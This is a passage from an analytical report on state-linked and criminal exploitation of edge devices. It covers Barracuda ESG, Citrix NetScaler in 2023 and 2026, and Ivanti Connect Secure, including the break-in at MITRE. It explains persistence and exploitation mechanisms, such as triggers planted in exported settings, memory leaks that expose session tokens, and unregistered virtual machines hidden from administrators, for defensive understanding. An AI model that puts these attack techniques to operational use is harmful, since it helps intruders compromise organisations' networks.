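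DEPTHCHARGE, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA calls Submarine, loaded itself into the gateway's mail service and waited for encrypted commands. It disguised its replies as ordinary email traffic. Its most unusual feature was the way it could spread to a new appliance. A customer who replaces a gateway usually exports the old one's settings and loads them onto the new one, to avoid entering everything again. Mandiant found that DEPTHCHARGE used this habit in four steps:

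1. The attackers placed a trigger, an instruction that a database carries out automatically, in the database that holds the gateway's settings.
2. The customer exported the settings, with the trigger among them, and imported them into a clean appliance.
3. On the new appliance, the trigger created a file with a specially written name.
4. Another part of Barracuda's software opened files in an old-fashioned way that can treat a file name as a command. When it came to this file, it ran the command, which installed DEPTHCHARGE.

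The last step resembles the original vulnerability, since both made the gateway run a file name as a command. But the fault was in a different part of the software, so fixing how the gateway handled TAR files would not by itself have blocked this step. Mandiant says the malware survived a complete replacement of the device in a small number of cases. Mandiant and Barracuda notified the victims.

The third tool consisted of a launcher, FOXGLOVE, and the backdoor it started, FOXTROT, which could record keystrokes, transfer files and relay traffic. This pair was the only new tool that the attackers had not written specifically for Barracuda's appliances. It could run on other Linux machines, so Mandiant thinks the attackers meant to use it to move further into a victim's network.

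Mandiant found SKIPJACK on about 5.8 per cent of the hacked appliances and DEPTHCHARGE on about 2.64 per cent. Since the group had hacked only about one ESG appliance in twenty, DEPTHCHARGE reached roughly one in 750 of all those in use. The group installed SKIPJACK mostly at government and technology organisations, DEPTHCHARGE at US and foreign government bodies, technology firms and IT providers, and FOXTROT only at government or government-related organisations. The Record adds that the governments that received the later malware were typically national ones, which suggests that the group was less interested in keeping access to the small towns it had hacked the previous autumn.

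The attackers also prepared ways back in that did not depend on this malware. They created extra user accounts, with names made of four random characters, on about 5 per cent of the hacked appliances. They searched the mail stored on the gateways for passwords. According to TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks*, in several cases they found one and used it to log in to the victim's webmail on the first attempt. Mandiant thinks they did this to keep reading mailboxes after Barracuda cleaned up the gateways.

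### Did exploitation continue after the patch?

In its August report, Mandiant stated that neither it nor Barracuda had found any appliance newly hacked through CVE-2023-2868 since the patch of 20 May. If that is right, in both surges the attackers tried harder to keep access but gained no new victims. By contrast, the number of victims in the 2024 attacks on Ivanti's VPN gateways rose from fewer than twenty to 1,700 in days.

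The finding rests on better data than usual, because Barracuda gave Mandiant telemetry from its whole fleet of appliances. But Barracuda was Mandiant's client and had an interest in showing that its patch worked. The August report also describes the later malware as going to targets that the group compromised before the patch "or shortly following Barracuda's remediation guidance", which literally means that some break-ins came after the patch. Mandiant probably meant that the group installed the malware shortly after the guidance, since the literal reading would contradict its main finding.

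The FBI appeared to disagree. On 23 August, six days before Mandiant's report, it warned that Barracuda's patches were "ineffective" and said it "continues to observe active intrusions". It told customers to remove all ESG appliances immediately.

Much of this is compatible with Mandiant's account. An appliance that the group hacked in November and still had a backdoor in August was an active intrusion, whether or not the original flaw still worked. The patches were ineffective in the sense that they had not removed the attackers. Mandiant also accepted that a limited number of earlier victims were still at risk. The FBI's summary is about "exploited" appliances, which the FBI says remained at risk even with the patches installed.

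The FBI and Mandiant disagree about whether the exploit still worked on a patched appliance. The FBI considered all affected appliances "vulnerable to this exploit". Riaz Lakhani, Barracuda's chief information security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully addressed the flaw. The FBI's warning contains no example of a successful attack on a patched, previously clean appliance, so Mandiant's finding is better supported. The warning's title, in which Chinese hackers continue to "globally exploit" the flaw, makes the August 2023 activity sound broader than the warning's evidence supports.

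Barracuda pushed the patch out to the appliances itself, a day or two after discovering the attacks. Exchange customers had to install Microsoft's patch themselves, and many were slow to do so. UNC4841 may never have had the chance to hack thousands more gateways, so the lack of new victims does not show that it was holding back.

### Had the group prepared for the day of discovery?

Hackers often abandon malware for edge devices once defenders have found it because, according to Mandiant, maintaining the code usually isn't worth the effort after the vulnerability becomes public. UNC4841 instead deployed its most elaborate tools after discovery. In its August report, quoted by SC Media, Mandiant concluded that the group had expected a clean-up and had prepared for it "by creating tooling in advance".

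The timing and design of DEPTHCHARGE both support this. It appeared on 30 May, only eleven or twelve days after Barracuda discovered the attacks. It hid in the exported settings, which is useful mainly if the owner wipes or replaces the appliance. Barracuda did not recommend replacement until 31 May, so the attackers had evidently anticipated what their victims would do.

But the group may have done this thinking in late May. It altered at least nine malware components within about three days, so it clearly had programmers who could work fast. It had also had access to the appliances for seven months and could have studied Barracuda's software in that time. Ten days might have been enough to write DEPTHCHARGE, especially if someone already knew of the weakness it used. Once Barracuda was sending clean-up scripts, an experienced group could guess that wiping or replacing the appliances might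 follow. Barracuda also sent notices through the appliance's own interface, where an intruder might have read them.

A copy of DEPTHCHARGE from before 18 May would show that UNC4841 had built it in advance, but Mandiant first saw it on 30 May. In 2024 Mandiant stated its conclusion more cautiously, writing that the group "may have anticipated" the replacement. Some preparation seems likely, but it is unclear whether the group had finished tools waiting or only the knowledge to build them quickly.

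### Why Barracuda replaced the hardware

Barracuda's notice in June told customers to replace hacked appliances "regardless of patch version level", as Security Affairs reported. This was unusual, because the owner of a hacked appliance can normally reimage it by wiping it and reinstalling the software from a recovery partition, a reserved part of its disk. In a statement quoted by Uren, John Palmisano of Mandiant said Barracuda decided against reimaging because the attackers were sophisticated and the company lacked "full visibility into all compromised appliances". An intruder with full control of an appliance could in principle alter the recovery partition too.

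Palmisano and Lakhani both described the replacement as a precaution, so the advice to replace appliances is not evidence that the patch failed to close the flaw. Barracuda could fix the vulnerability everywhere and still be unable to prove that any particular hacked appliance was clean.

Customers who replaced their hardware still risked reinstalling DEPTHCHARGE if they loaded their old settings onto the new device, and stolen passwords still worked. Rapid7 (2023) listed the credentials that customers also had to change, including those that connected the gateway to the directory of staff accounts, file server credentials, and the private keys that prove a server's identity.

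Uren thought that by using hard-to-remove malware on a massive scale, and so forcing private companies into expensive repairs, the group had behaved more like criminals. He did not object to spies using such malware in itself. He wrote this in June, before Mandiant published its percentages. According to those figures, the new malware of the second surge reached only a small share of the hacked appliances, and Mandiant argued from this that the campaign "was not opportunistic". But every customer with a hacked appliance received the same advice, because nobody could be sure which appliances were clean. Barracuda told TechTarget that it would replace the appliances free of charge.

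UNC4841 returned to the same product within months, using a new zero-day against high-profile Barracuda customers in December 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *China’s UNC4841 pivots to new Barracuda ESG zero-day*. Barracuda again sent the update to all active appliances itself, and disclosed the vulnerability three days later, on 24 December.

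## Citrix NetScaler, 2023 and 2026: quiet spying followed by a crowd

The US company Citrix makes NetScaler, a line of edge devices that spread incoming traffic across an organisation's servers and let staff log in from outside. Attackers used unknown NetScaler flaws for about six weeks in 2023 and for more than three weeks in 2026. Both times, many more attackers joined in after someone published exploit code. The Barracuda attackers sped up when exposure was near, but investigators have not reported that the first NetScaler attackers did so in either year.

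### How Citrix Bleed leaked session tokens

The 2023 flaw, CVE-2023-4966, leaked the contents of a server's memory. Researchers nicknamed it Citrix Bleed after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software that did the same. Citrix Bleed affected appliances that customers had set up as a remote-access gateway or a login server. Attackers could exploit it without a password, according to SecurityWeek's *Recent NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited as Zero-Day Since August*.

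The mistake was in how the appliance answered a routine request for details of its login service. The reply had to include the appliance's own web address, and the software copied this address from the request, several times over. An attacker could misuse this in four steps:

1. The attacker sent a request containing a false web address tens of thousands of characters long.
2. The appliance wrote its reply into a reserved area of memory with room for 131,072 bytes. The text did not fit, so the function that wrote it stopped at the end of the area.
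3. The function then reported the length that the text would have had if there had been enough room.
4. The appliance took this number as the length of the reply. It sent the whole reserved area, plus whatever came next in memory.

If the full text would have taken 140,000 bytes, for example, the attacker received 8,928 bytes unrelated to the reply. On a busy appliance, these bytes often included session tokens, the long strings that the appliance gives to users' browsers after login. The browser sends its token with each later request so that the user does not have to log in again for every page.

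The attacker could repeat the request until the appliance returned a useful token. Mandiant found that the appliance kept no log of requests to the vulnerable address, so the theft itself left investigators little evidence.

### Why stolen sessions outlasted the patch

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. The appliance asks for both only when a session begins. After that, it treats anyone who presents the token as the user who logged in. Security Affairs reported that attackers used Citrix Bleed to take over existing sessions and so bypass multi-factor login.

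The patch stopped the appliance from leaking more tokens, but it did not cancel those already in use. *Critical Citrix Bug Exploited as a Zero-Day, 'Patching Is Not Enough'*, a page from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), quotes a post by Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, warning that the sessions "will persist after the update". He told organisations to install the patch and end all active sessions. Ending the sessions forced every user to log in again and stopped the stolen tokens from working.

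The Barracuda attackers had to write special malware to survive a clean-up, whereas an attacker using Citrix Bleed could copy tokens before a customer patched and log in with them afterwards, without leaving anything on the appliance. But a token stops working when its user logs out or the session times out, so an attacker who wanted to stay had to use it quickly to set up another way in.

### Who used Citrix Bleed?

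Mandiant traced the first attacks to late August 2023. Citrix released the fix on 10 October, and on 17 October Mandiant reported that attackers had been using the flaw as a zero-day. During that week, customers knew that the vulnerability was serious but not that anyone had exploited it.

Investigators never publicly tied the early attacks to a state. In October 2023, HKCERT described the attackers as unknown. Mandiant had seen victims among government bodies, technology companies and professional services firms. Spies often target such organizations, but so do criminals seeking valuable data.

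These attacks are easy to confuse with an earlier campaign against the same product. In July 2023 Citrix patched CVE-2023-3519, a different NetScaler flaw that let attackers run their own code. Mandiant suspected a Chinese espionage group, according to SC Media's *China-backed hackers suspected in NetScaler RCE attacks*. The attackers had used the flaw in June against a critical infrastructure organisation and stolen data about its user accounts and permissions. The same group could have later found Citrix Bleed, but there is no public evidence that it did.

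About a week after Mandiant's report, the security company Assetnote published an analysis of Citrix Bleed with working exploit code, and mass exploitation followed. At the end of October, Mandiant was tracking four uncategorized groups using the flaw, and there were probably others outside its investigations.

Some of the newcomers were criminals. LockBit supplied ransomware to other hackers, called affiliates, in return for a share of the ransoms. In November 2023, US and Australian agencies warned that LockBit affiliates were exploiting Citrix Bleed. The warning was based partly on information from Boeing, whose parts and distribution business the affiliates had hacked.

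Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs lists two more LockBit victims, the Chinese bank ICBC and the port operator DP World, in SC Media's *2 new forms of malware exploited Citrix Netscaler devices*. He mentions them in passing, without evidence. DP World is a doubtful example because the company said it had found no ransomware on its systems. Nobody has published a breakdown of the wave by attacker, so LockBit's share is unknown. That share may look bigger than it was because LockBit's victims were large companies whose trouble made the news.

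The available evidence does not show that the first attackers worked for a state, or that they attacked more organisations as the 10 October fix approached. The reported rise in attacks came after the fix and the publication of exploit code, and criminals carried out at least some of them.

### September 2026: warnings before the fix

In September 2026 the suspicion of state involvement was stronger, and the attacks became public before Citrix had a patch. Attackers were exploiting two new NetScaler flaws. CVE-2026-88771 is a failure to check input properly that lets an outsider run commands on an appliance with default settings. CVE-2026-88772 is a memory overflow that attackers can use only if DTLS, a protocol for encrypted connections, is switched on, as it is by default on NetScaler's VPN servers. Attackers can exploit either flaw without the other, according to Help Net Security's *Citrix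 NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks (CVE-2026-88771, CVE-2026-88772)*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Earliest known use of CVE-2026-88772 |
| 21–25 September | European government sources privately warn organisations of attacks |
| 24 September | A decoy run by the company GreyNoise records an attack |
| 25 September | Rumours of a NetScaler zero-day appear on Reddit |
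| 26 September | Security firms and officials telephone organisations and tell them to disconnect |
| 27 September | Citrix discloses and patches eight flaws, including the two under attack |
| 27–29 September | The company watchTowr publishes exploit code for CVE-2026-88771, and mass scanning begins |
| 3 October | Citrix discloses another exploited flaw, CVE-2026-88779 |

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre seems to have been one of the first to raise the alarm. IT suppliers passed on warnings, apparently from the centre, that fed the rumours on Reddit. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said European government sources had been warning organisations all week. TechCentral.ie's *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts* reported that the phone calls on 26 September came before any public guidance from Citrix or a government.

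The only sure protection at that point was to switch the appliance off. *Assume compromise* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that some Dutch hospitals did so, and that their patients could not use the online portals.

Private warnings can protect organisations that would otherwise have to wait for a patch, but they are hard to keep from the attackers. By 25 September, anyone could have learned from Reddit that someone had noticed attacks on NetScaler. The intruders may have known sooner if they were reading a victim's email or saw hacked appliances going offline. The window between disclosure and patching was therefore open for at least two days.

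CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to deal with the two exploited flaws by 30 September. But it asked organisations that suspected a break-in to preserve evidence first, because installing the update might destroy traces of the attack. The Dutch centre likewise advised customers to copy the appliance's memory and at least a month of logs before updating. Following this advice left appliances vulnerable, or offline, for a little longer.

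### Tools that hid inside the appliance

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Defending Against Active Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Appliances* (2026), published with Mandiant on 29 September, describes the attacks that exploited CVE-2026-88772. The intruders sent malformed DTLS messages that crashed the program handling network traffic and gave them full control of the appliance. They then installed two tools that investigators had not seen before.

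The first, WHIPSHOT, was a web shell disguised as a Debian package, an ordinary type of Linux installation file. Web servers do not normally run these packages, so the attackers changed the server's settings so that it would. WHIPSHOT took its commands from the headers of web requests, where few administrators would look, and answered with a fake "page not found" error. It passed the commands to SLAPSHOT, which relayed the attackers' traffic into the internal network.

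In other intrusions, the attackers disguised requests to the web shell as image requests, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* (2026). Beaumont added that the attackers used a different web shell on each hacked appliance and deleted traces of their work.

These precautions suggest that the attackers wanted long-term access to particular networks. They also make it harder for outsiders to count the victims. After the Exchange attacks, security companies could estimate the number of victims because many servers had similar web shells, but Beaumont pointed out that in this case only the attackers could scan for the shells remotely.

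The start date is equally uncertain. Citrix's script for finding signs of a break-in relied on logs, but appliances regularly overwrite old logs, and Beaumont thought many probably already had. On 30 September Jones (2026), in *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler*, described attacks going back more than a month, which would put the first of them in August. Whittaker noted that Mandiant might move its date back as it investigated more cases. So the campaign began on 3 September at the latest.

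### Exploit code and the crowd

Shortly after Citrix released the patches, watchTowr published a technical analysis of CVE-2026-88771 and code that exploited it. Xavier Bellekens, chief executive of Lupovis, which runs decoy systems, said his sensors recorded attempts against NetScaler within minutes. In Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)*, he said the attackers were scanning the whole internet for unpatched appliances.

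The Shadowserver Foundation, which monitors the internet for exposed systems, counted more than 20,000 NetScaler devices online. Beaumont scanned firmware versions and estimated that customers had patched fewer than 10 per cent of devices. If that estimate held for all the devices Shadowserver counted, more than 18,000 were still vulnerable. Censys, a scanning company, counted about 42,000 hosts but could not tell which were vulnerable.

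The timing is good evidence that the code set off the scanning. Attackers sometimes work out an exploit from a patch by themselves, but many would be unlikely to finish within minutes of each other, just after watchTowr's publication.

Comparing the two flaws seems to support this. Citrix patched both on the same day, and the first mass attacks that researchers recorded used CVE-2026-88771, the one with public exploit code. But that flaw was also easier to exploit and affected more appliances, so attackers might have preferred it anyway. On 29 September watchTowr published an analysis of CVE-2026-88772 as well, along with a tool for detecting vulnerable appliances. Help Net Security thought that wider exploitation of this second flaw had probably begun too.

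Lupovis counted attempts, which far outnumber successful break-ins. Some may not have been hostile. Justin Moore of the security company Arctic Wolf warned in SC Media that some scanning after a disclosure comes from automated vulnerability scanners and researchers hoping for a reward. The attempts show that many people had the exploit by then, but not how many organisations they hacked.

On 3 October Citrix disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-88779, which attackers had used to crash appliances. *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that even appliances with all the September patches were attacked. watchTowr's researchers suspected that the crashes were meant to speed up attacks through CVE-2026-88771, according to iTnews' *NetScaler builds that fixed zero-days carry critical flaw, too*.

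This is plausible because those attacks inserted a fake crash message into the appliance's log, and causing a real crash might have made the appliance process it sooner. On a patched appliance, the trick could no longer work, so the attacker would only have caused an outage. Such outages would be consistent with someone trying the same attack on every address without first checking which appliances were vulnerable.

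Citrix then disclosed another critical flaw, in the versions it had released to fix the September flaws. Citrix knew of no attacks using it. Customers who had patched quickly and who used NetScaler to log staff in to other services had to update again.

### Did the first attackers speed up before the patch?

A group that knew of the warnings had a reason and an opportunity to use its exploit more widely between about 21 and 27 September, but the evidence that it did so is weak.

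The most suggestive evidence is a zero-day attack that GreyNoise recorded on 24 September, more than three days before disclosure, against a decoy posing as a NetScaler gateway. Targeted attacks rarely reach decoys, so the attackers may have been attacking more widely by then. But it was a single unsuccessful attempt, and the decoy may have looked like a worthwhile target. The attacker also tried to hide a web shell behind the address of a fake stylesheet and to cover tracks in the logs, which someone who had given up on keeping the exploit secret would have had less reason to do.

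The victim counts do not show whether break-ins surged between disclosure and patching. Mandiant and Google knew of dozens of hacked organisations in North America and Europe by the end of September. Beaumont was tracking more than 100. A total of 100 victims over the 24 days from 3 to 27 September could mean about four a day, or ten in the first three weeks and ninety in the last few days. Investigators would need the date of each break-in to tell which, and nobody has published those dates. Researchers quoted by TechCentral.ie just after the patch said that confirmed break-ins were not widespread, which counts against a very large surge over that weekend.

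It is also unclear whether the first attackers were a single group. Google's report links suspected state hackers to CVE-2026-88772, while the mass attacks used CVE-2026-88771. SC Media reported that some experts think separate groups with different aims were using the two flaws. But someone had also exploited CVE-2026-88771 before the patch, and Help Net Security treats the initial attackers as having used both.

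Beaumont's advice to administrators fits the second view. He told them to search their logs for text much like the false crash messages that later appeared in attacks through CVE-2026-88771. The victims he described therefore probably include organisations hacked through that flaw. He thought the initial attackers were spies, who could have been one group with two exploits or two groups working at the same time.

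### Which state?

Carmakal attributed the first targeted intrusions to "advanced and suspected state-sponsored threat actors" but did not name a group or country. Beaumont had guessed the same a day or two earlier because the attackers had ample resources and seemed to be after information. The victims worked in government, telecommunications, finance, education, and legal and professional services. That pattern fits espionage, but many states would be interested in those targets.

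Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable gave a more general reason to suspect spies. By Tenable's count, about two-thirds of the threat activity against NetScaler over the previous seven years came from advanced persistent threat groups, which are usually state hackers, and the rest came from ransomware crews. This makes a state a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't show who was responsible in this case.

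No one is known to have publicly attributed the attacks to a named group. One obvious candidate is UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group that Google now calls Armory Castle and has seen attacking edge devices since 2023. The group was active at the time. In August 2026 it began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in BeyondTrust Remote Support, a tool for helping staff remotely. By early September it was also exploiting one in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual machines, according to Help Net Security's *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (2026).

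However, none of this connects the group with NetScaler. The tools Google found in the other two campaigns have different names from WHIPSHOT and SLAPSHOT, and many groups attack edge devices. Google publicly blamed Armory Castle for the BeyondTrust attacks in October and the vCenter attacks in November. It would probably have named the group in the NetScaler case too if it had found equally good evidence, although its investigation may have been unfinished.

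### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Customers had much less time to respond in 2026 than in 2023. In 2023 about two weeks passed between the fix and the publication of exploit code, and an organisation that patched and ended its sessions in that time could avoid the crowd. In 2026 the gap was two days at most, and it began on a Sunday. A customer who planned to update during the next week's maintenance was probably too late.

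In both years, owners whose appliances the first attackers had hacked needed to do more than patch, but the extra work was harder in 2026. Administrators in 2023 could cancel the stolen tokens with a few commands, while in 2026 they had to search each appliance for a hidden web shell and change any passwords the attackers might have stolen.

The crowds may also have differed. In 2023 they included ransomware crews, and agencies linked LockBit affiliates to the flaw within six weeks of the fix. Early reports on 2026 describe indiscriminate scanning and data theft but name no ransomware crew. Such a link can take weeks to emerge, because criminals often break in first and demand money later.

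Once an exploit is public, the group that first used it can use it as freely as everyone else without its break-ins standing out. When BeyondTrust disclosed its flaw in October 2026, Google warned that Armory Castle and others "have historically conducted broad, opportunistic exploitation" once a flaw became public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Espionage Actor Actively Targeting Critical BeyondTrust Flaw* (2026). Nobody has shown whether the first NetScaler attackers did the same, but the evidence is better for the 2024 attacks on Ivanti's VPN gateways.

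## Ivanti Connect Secure, 2024: from fewer than twenty victims to 1,700 in days

Ivanti Connect Secure is a VPN gateway whose technology the US software company Ivanti acquired with Pulse Secure in 2020. In December 2023 a suspected Chinese espionage group was using two unknown flaws in it to break into a small number of organisations. Ivanti disclosed the flaws on 10 January 2024. Four days later, more than 1,700 gateways carried a web shell that investigators had previously seen only in the group's attacks.

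Volexity concluded that this group, which it calls UTA0178 and Mandiant calls UNC5221, had carried out the mass attack itself, and a Microsoft researcher agreed. Investigators have not made as strong a case that Hafnium or the first NetScaler attackers did the same, so this is the clearest reported example of one group switching from quiet to mass exploitation.

### How the two flaws combined

Programs can give the gateway instructions by requesting particular web addresses. Most of these addresses require an administrator's login, but a few work without one. The first flaw, CVE-2023-46805, let an attacker bypass the login. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, described it as a trivial directory traversal, a trick that uses "../" to move up one folder. The attacker requested an address that began like one of the open ones, then used "../" to move to a protected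 one. The gateway checked only the beginning of the address, so it did not require a login.

The second flaw, CVE-2024-21887, was a command injection. Some of the protected addresses inserted text from the request into an operating-system command, so an attacker could add their own command. NCSC New Zealand (2024) described the flaw as exploitable by an authenticated administrator, which would normally make it much less dangerous. Combined with the first flaw, it let anyone who could reach the gateway run commands on it without a password.

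Ivanti had no patch ready on 10 January, so it gave customers a settings file to load into the gateway as a workaround. The file blocked the directory traversal but left the command injection in place, so customers who used it were safe only until somebody found another way around the login.

### From the first attacks to the first patches

Volexity discovered the attacks on a customer's network in early December 2023. The Stack, a technology news site, dated the first use of the exploits to 3 December. According to Rapid7 (2024), the intruders in the attack Volexity investigated installed web shells and added backdoors to legitimate files.

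| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2023 | Earliest known use of the exploits |
| 31 December | First evidence of the break-in at the research organisation MITRE |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses the flaws and offers a workaround |
| 11 January | Widespread scanning and break-ins begin |
| 14 January | Volexity finds more than 1,700 hacked gateways |
| 15 January | Volexity publishes its count, and attacks by other groups increase |
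| 19 January | CISA orders federal agencies to apply the workaround |
| 31 January | Ivanti patches some versions, and CISA orders agencies to disconnect their gateways |

At disclosure, Ivanti knew of fewer than ten affected customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ivanti Zero-Days Exploited By Multiple Actors Globally* (2024). CRN's *Ivanti VPN Vulnerabilities Seeing ‘Mass Exploitation’* reported that Ivanti raised the figure to "less than 20" later that week. Both figures counted only the victims that investigators had found by then. MITRE, for example, probably did not yet know it had been hacked.

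Customers then had to rely on the workaround for three weeks. Ivanti had planned to release the first patches in the week of 22 January and the last in the week of 19 February, but the first came out on 31 January, and only for some versions. Many customers were slow to apply even the workaround. Almost a week after disclosure, the Shadowserver Foundation still found 6,809 gateways vulnerable to the login bypass, according to The Record's *Ivanti spots ‘sharp increase’ in targeting of VPN*.

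The mass attack started the day after disclosure, so the attackers could have acted on the announcement alone, without a leak from Ivanti or its partners. They may have had earlier clues, since Volexity had been investigating for about a month, and the workaround's file name contains the date 7 January, which suggests that Ivanti had the file ready three days before disclosure. But investigators have not reported a rise in victims before 10 January. If the group knew that disclosure was coming, it apparently kept to its small number of targets until the announcement.

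### How Volexity counted the hacked gateways

Many of the gateways hacked on 11 January carried a version of GIFTEDVISITOR, a web shell that Volexity knew from the December attacks. Volexity worked out how to detect it remotely and scanned Ivanti gateways around the world. By 14 January it had found the web shell on more than 1,700 of them.

The true number was probably higher. TechTarget's *Ivanti zero-day flaws under 'widespread' exploitation* (2024) reported that the scan did not work on gateways that were offline or already had the workaround. The count therefore missed customers who reacted quickly, even if the attackers had reached them first. A scan for GIFTEDVISITOR would also miss gateways that carried only a different web shell.

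Reports disagree about how many addresses Volexity scanned. SecurityWeek's *Government, Military Targeted as Widespread Exploitation of Ivanti Zero-Days Begins* gives roughly 50,000, while Help Net Security's *1,700 Ivanti VPN devices compromised. Are yours among them?* (2024) gives roughly 30,000. Volexity may have revised its post between the two articles, but neither article explains the difference. The count of 1,700 hacked gateways is the same either way, but it would be 3.4 per cent of 50,000 addresses or 5.7 per cent of 30,000.

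Censys (2024) found just over 26,000 Connect Secure hosts on 22 January, while The Stack reported a Shadowserver count of about 17,000. By Shadowserver's count, the attackers had hacked roughly one gateway in ten. Even this lower count may include addresses without a working gateway.

The figure of 20 counts customers known to Ivanti, and the figure of 1,700 counts devices found in a global scan, so the difference between them does not measure growth in the number of victims. One organisation may own several gateways. Volexity did no similar scan before disclosure, so some of the 1,700 devices could have carried the web shell since December.

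Most of the increase was nevertheless probably real. Several organisations told Volexity that their gateways had been hacked on 11 January, the day the scanning began. The victims were also different. Volexity described the earlier attacks as highly targeted, whereas the 1,700 gateways belonged to organisations all over the world, from small businesses to Fortune 500 companies and military departments, which suggests that the attackers hacked any gateway they could reach.

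### Did the same group carry out the mass attack?

Volexity attributed the mass attack to UTA0178 with "medium confidence". In the passage SecurityWeek quotes, it cited the fact that the web shell was identical to the one used in the earlier attacks and that the mass attack came very soon after the details became public.

The web shell is better evidence here than in the Exchange case. The Exchange attackers mostly used the widely available China Chopper, while GIFTEDVISITOR was custom malware that had become public only days earlier, if at all. Help Net Security calls the copies found in January a variant, so they may have differed slightly from the December version.

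The speed also points to a group that already had the exploit. An outsider would have had about a day to find both flaws, write an exploit that combined them and prepare a worldwide attack, with no patch from Ivanti to compare with the old code. Volexity's *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Exploitation*, a follow-up to its count, says the exploits were still not public when the attackers used them against so many gateways. Volexity also saw the scanners request unpublished file paths in its customers' logs. At first it could not rule out that a security researcher was responsible, but a researcher would have had no reason to leave a spy group's web shell on 1,700 machines.

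Christopher Glyer, a principal researcher at Microsoft's threat intelligence centre, was less cautious than Volexity. Vumetric's *Ivanti zero-day exploits explode* (2024) quotes him as writing that "mass exploitation by same actor started on January 11". Microsoft can observe many networks that Volexity cannot, so Glyer may have had his own evidence. But he was commenting on Volexity's figures and gave no separate reasons, so his statement adds only a little support. Lin and colleagues at Mandiant also saw broad exploitation by UNC5221 and other groups after disclosure, and thought that much of it was automated.

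The main alternative is that UTA0178 gave both its exploit and its web shell to another team, which would have left the same traces. The groups that attacked Exchange had shared tools before. But UTA0178 would still have had to decide it no longer needed to keep its tools to itself. Either way, the evidence suggests that the holders of the exploit changed how they used it within about a day of disclosure.

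### The attackers who followed

Other attackers were active by the time Volexity published its count on 15 January. Volexity named one of them UTA0188 and said the newcomers had "noticeably poorer operational security" than UTA0178, meaning they took less care to avoid detection. It had not established how they obtained the exploit. Help Net Security suggested that someone had shared it with them or that they had written their own, as several security researchers had by then.

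Volexity saw attacks by various groups increase from 15 January. Some of these attackers were probably criminals. GreyNoise found that attackers were using the two flaws to install cryptocurrency miners. Darktrace, a security company, treats these attacks as likely cybercrime, separate from the espionage that Volexity and Mandiant had described.

The count of 1,700 includes few if any victims of these newcomers, unlike the totals for Exchange. Volexity made the count a day before the newcomers' attacks increased, and looked only for a web shell associated with UTA0178.

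Ivanti also reported a sharp increase in activity after disclosure, but its statement covered both attacks and scans by security researchers. Kevin Beaumont was among the researchers scanning for vulnerable gateways. The statement is therefore evidence that interest in the flaws rose, but not of how many organisations were hacked.

### The break-in at MITRE

The most detailed public account of a single Ivanti intrusion comes from MITRE, the US non-profit research organisation that publishes the ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques. The intruders entered MITRE's Networked Experimentation, Research, and Virtualization Environment (NERVE), an unclassified network used for research and prototyping with outside partners. MITRE (2024) disclosed the break-in on 19 April and said it had found no sign that the intruders had reached its core business network or its partners' systems.

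Crumpton (2024), in *Technical Deep Dive*, dates the first evidence of the intrusion to 31 December 2023, when the attackers placed a web shell called ROOTROT on MITRE's Ivanti gateway. That was ten days before disclosure and eleven days before the mass attack began, so MITRE was one of the early victims, attacked while the group was still choosing its targets.

MITRE's staff used multi-factor authentication, but the intruders controlled the gateway that handled it. They took over the sessions of people who had already logged in, and they used the gateway's remote desktop feature to connect to machines inside NERVE. On 4 January they looked through users' bookmarks and shared files to learn how the network was organised.

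They then targeted the software that ran MITRE's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. By 5 January the intruders were using a stolen administrator account to control vCenter, the VMware console for managing these machines. On 7 January they installed a backdoor, BRICKSTORM, and another web shell, BEEFLUSH. They also created three virtual machines with names that followed MITRE's naming convention, and deleted one the same day.

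Crumpton and Clancy (2024), in *Infiltrating Defenses*, explain how the intruders hid some of their virtual machines:

1. They copied the files for a new virtual machine directly to one of the physical servers.
2. They started it with a low-level command, without registering it in vCenter, so it did not appear in the administrators' inventory.
3. They added a line to the server's startup script, so that the hidden machine would start again whenever the server restarted.

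The hidden machines contained BRICKSTORM and had two network connections, one to the internet and one to the administrators' part of the network. Patching or replacing the Ivanti gateway would not have removed these machines. An administrator could find them by comparing the list of registered machines with the list of running ones. Secure boot, a setting that checks the software a server loads when it starts, would have blocked this method of surviving a restart.

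The intruders had thus set up their most durable access at least three days before disclosure. This seems to have been an ordinary part of a long espionage operation, since nothing in MITRE's account suggests they knew the flaws were about to become public.

On 11 January, the day the mass attack began, someone added GIFTEDVISITOR to MITRE's gateway. Crumpton attributes this to the adversary that had already broken in. If that is right, it strengthens the case that one group was behind both the early, targeted intrusion and the mass attack. But the gateway was still reachable from the internet, so an automated attack on every available address would have hit it too. Crumpton does not explain how MITRE ruled out a second attacker.

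In a video statement, Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, described MITRE as one of "over 1700 organizations" hacked that January, although Volexity had counted devices rather than organisations. Volexity's count could have included MITRE's gateway because of the web shell added on 11 January, even though the break-in happened earlier.

The intruders stayed after disclosure. On 11 January they copied a system log, disguised as a logo image, to the gateway's help pages and downloaded it. On 19 January they took data out of NERVE through a web shell called BUSHWALK. From mid-February to mid-March they tried and failed to move into MITRE's corporate systems. Clancy said MITRE had followed all the recommendations from Ivanti and the US government, which "were clearly not enough".

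MITRE later said a Chinese state adversary was responsible. Crumpton bases the link to UNC5221 on traces that matched those in Mandiant's report, so this attribution depends on Mandiant's. CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, but MITRE published no further evidence about which part of the Chinese state was involved.

### What did the mass attack gain?

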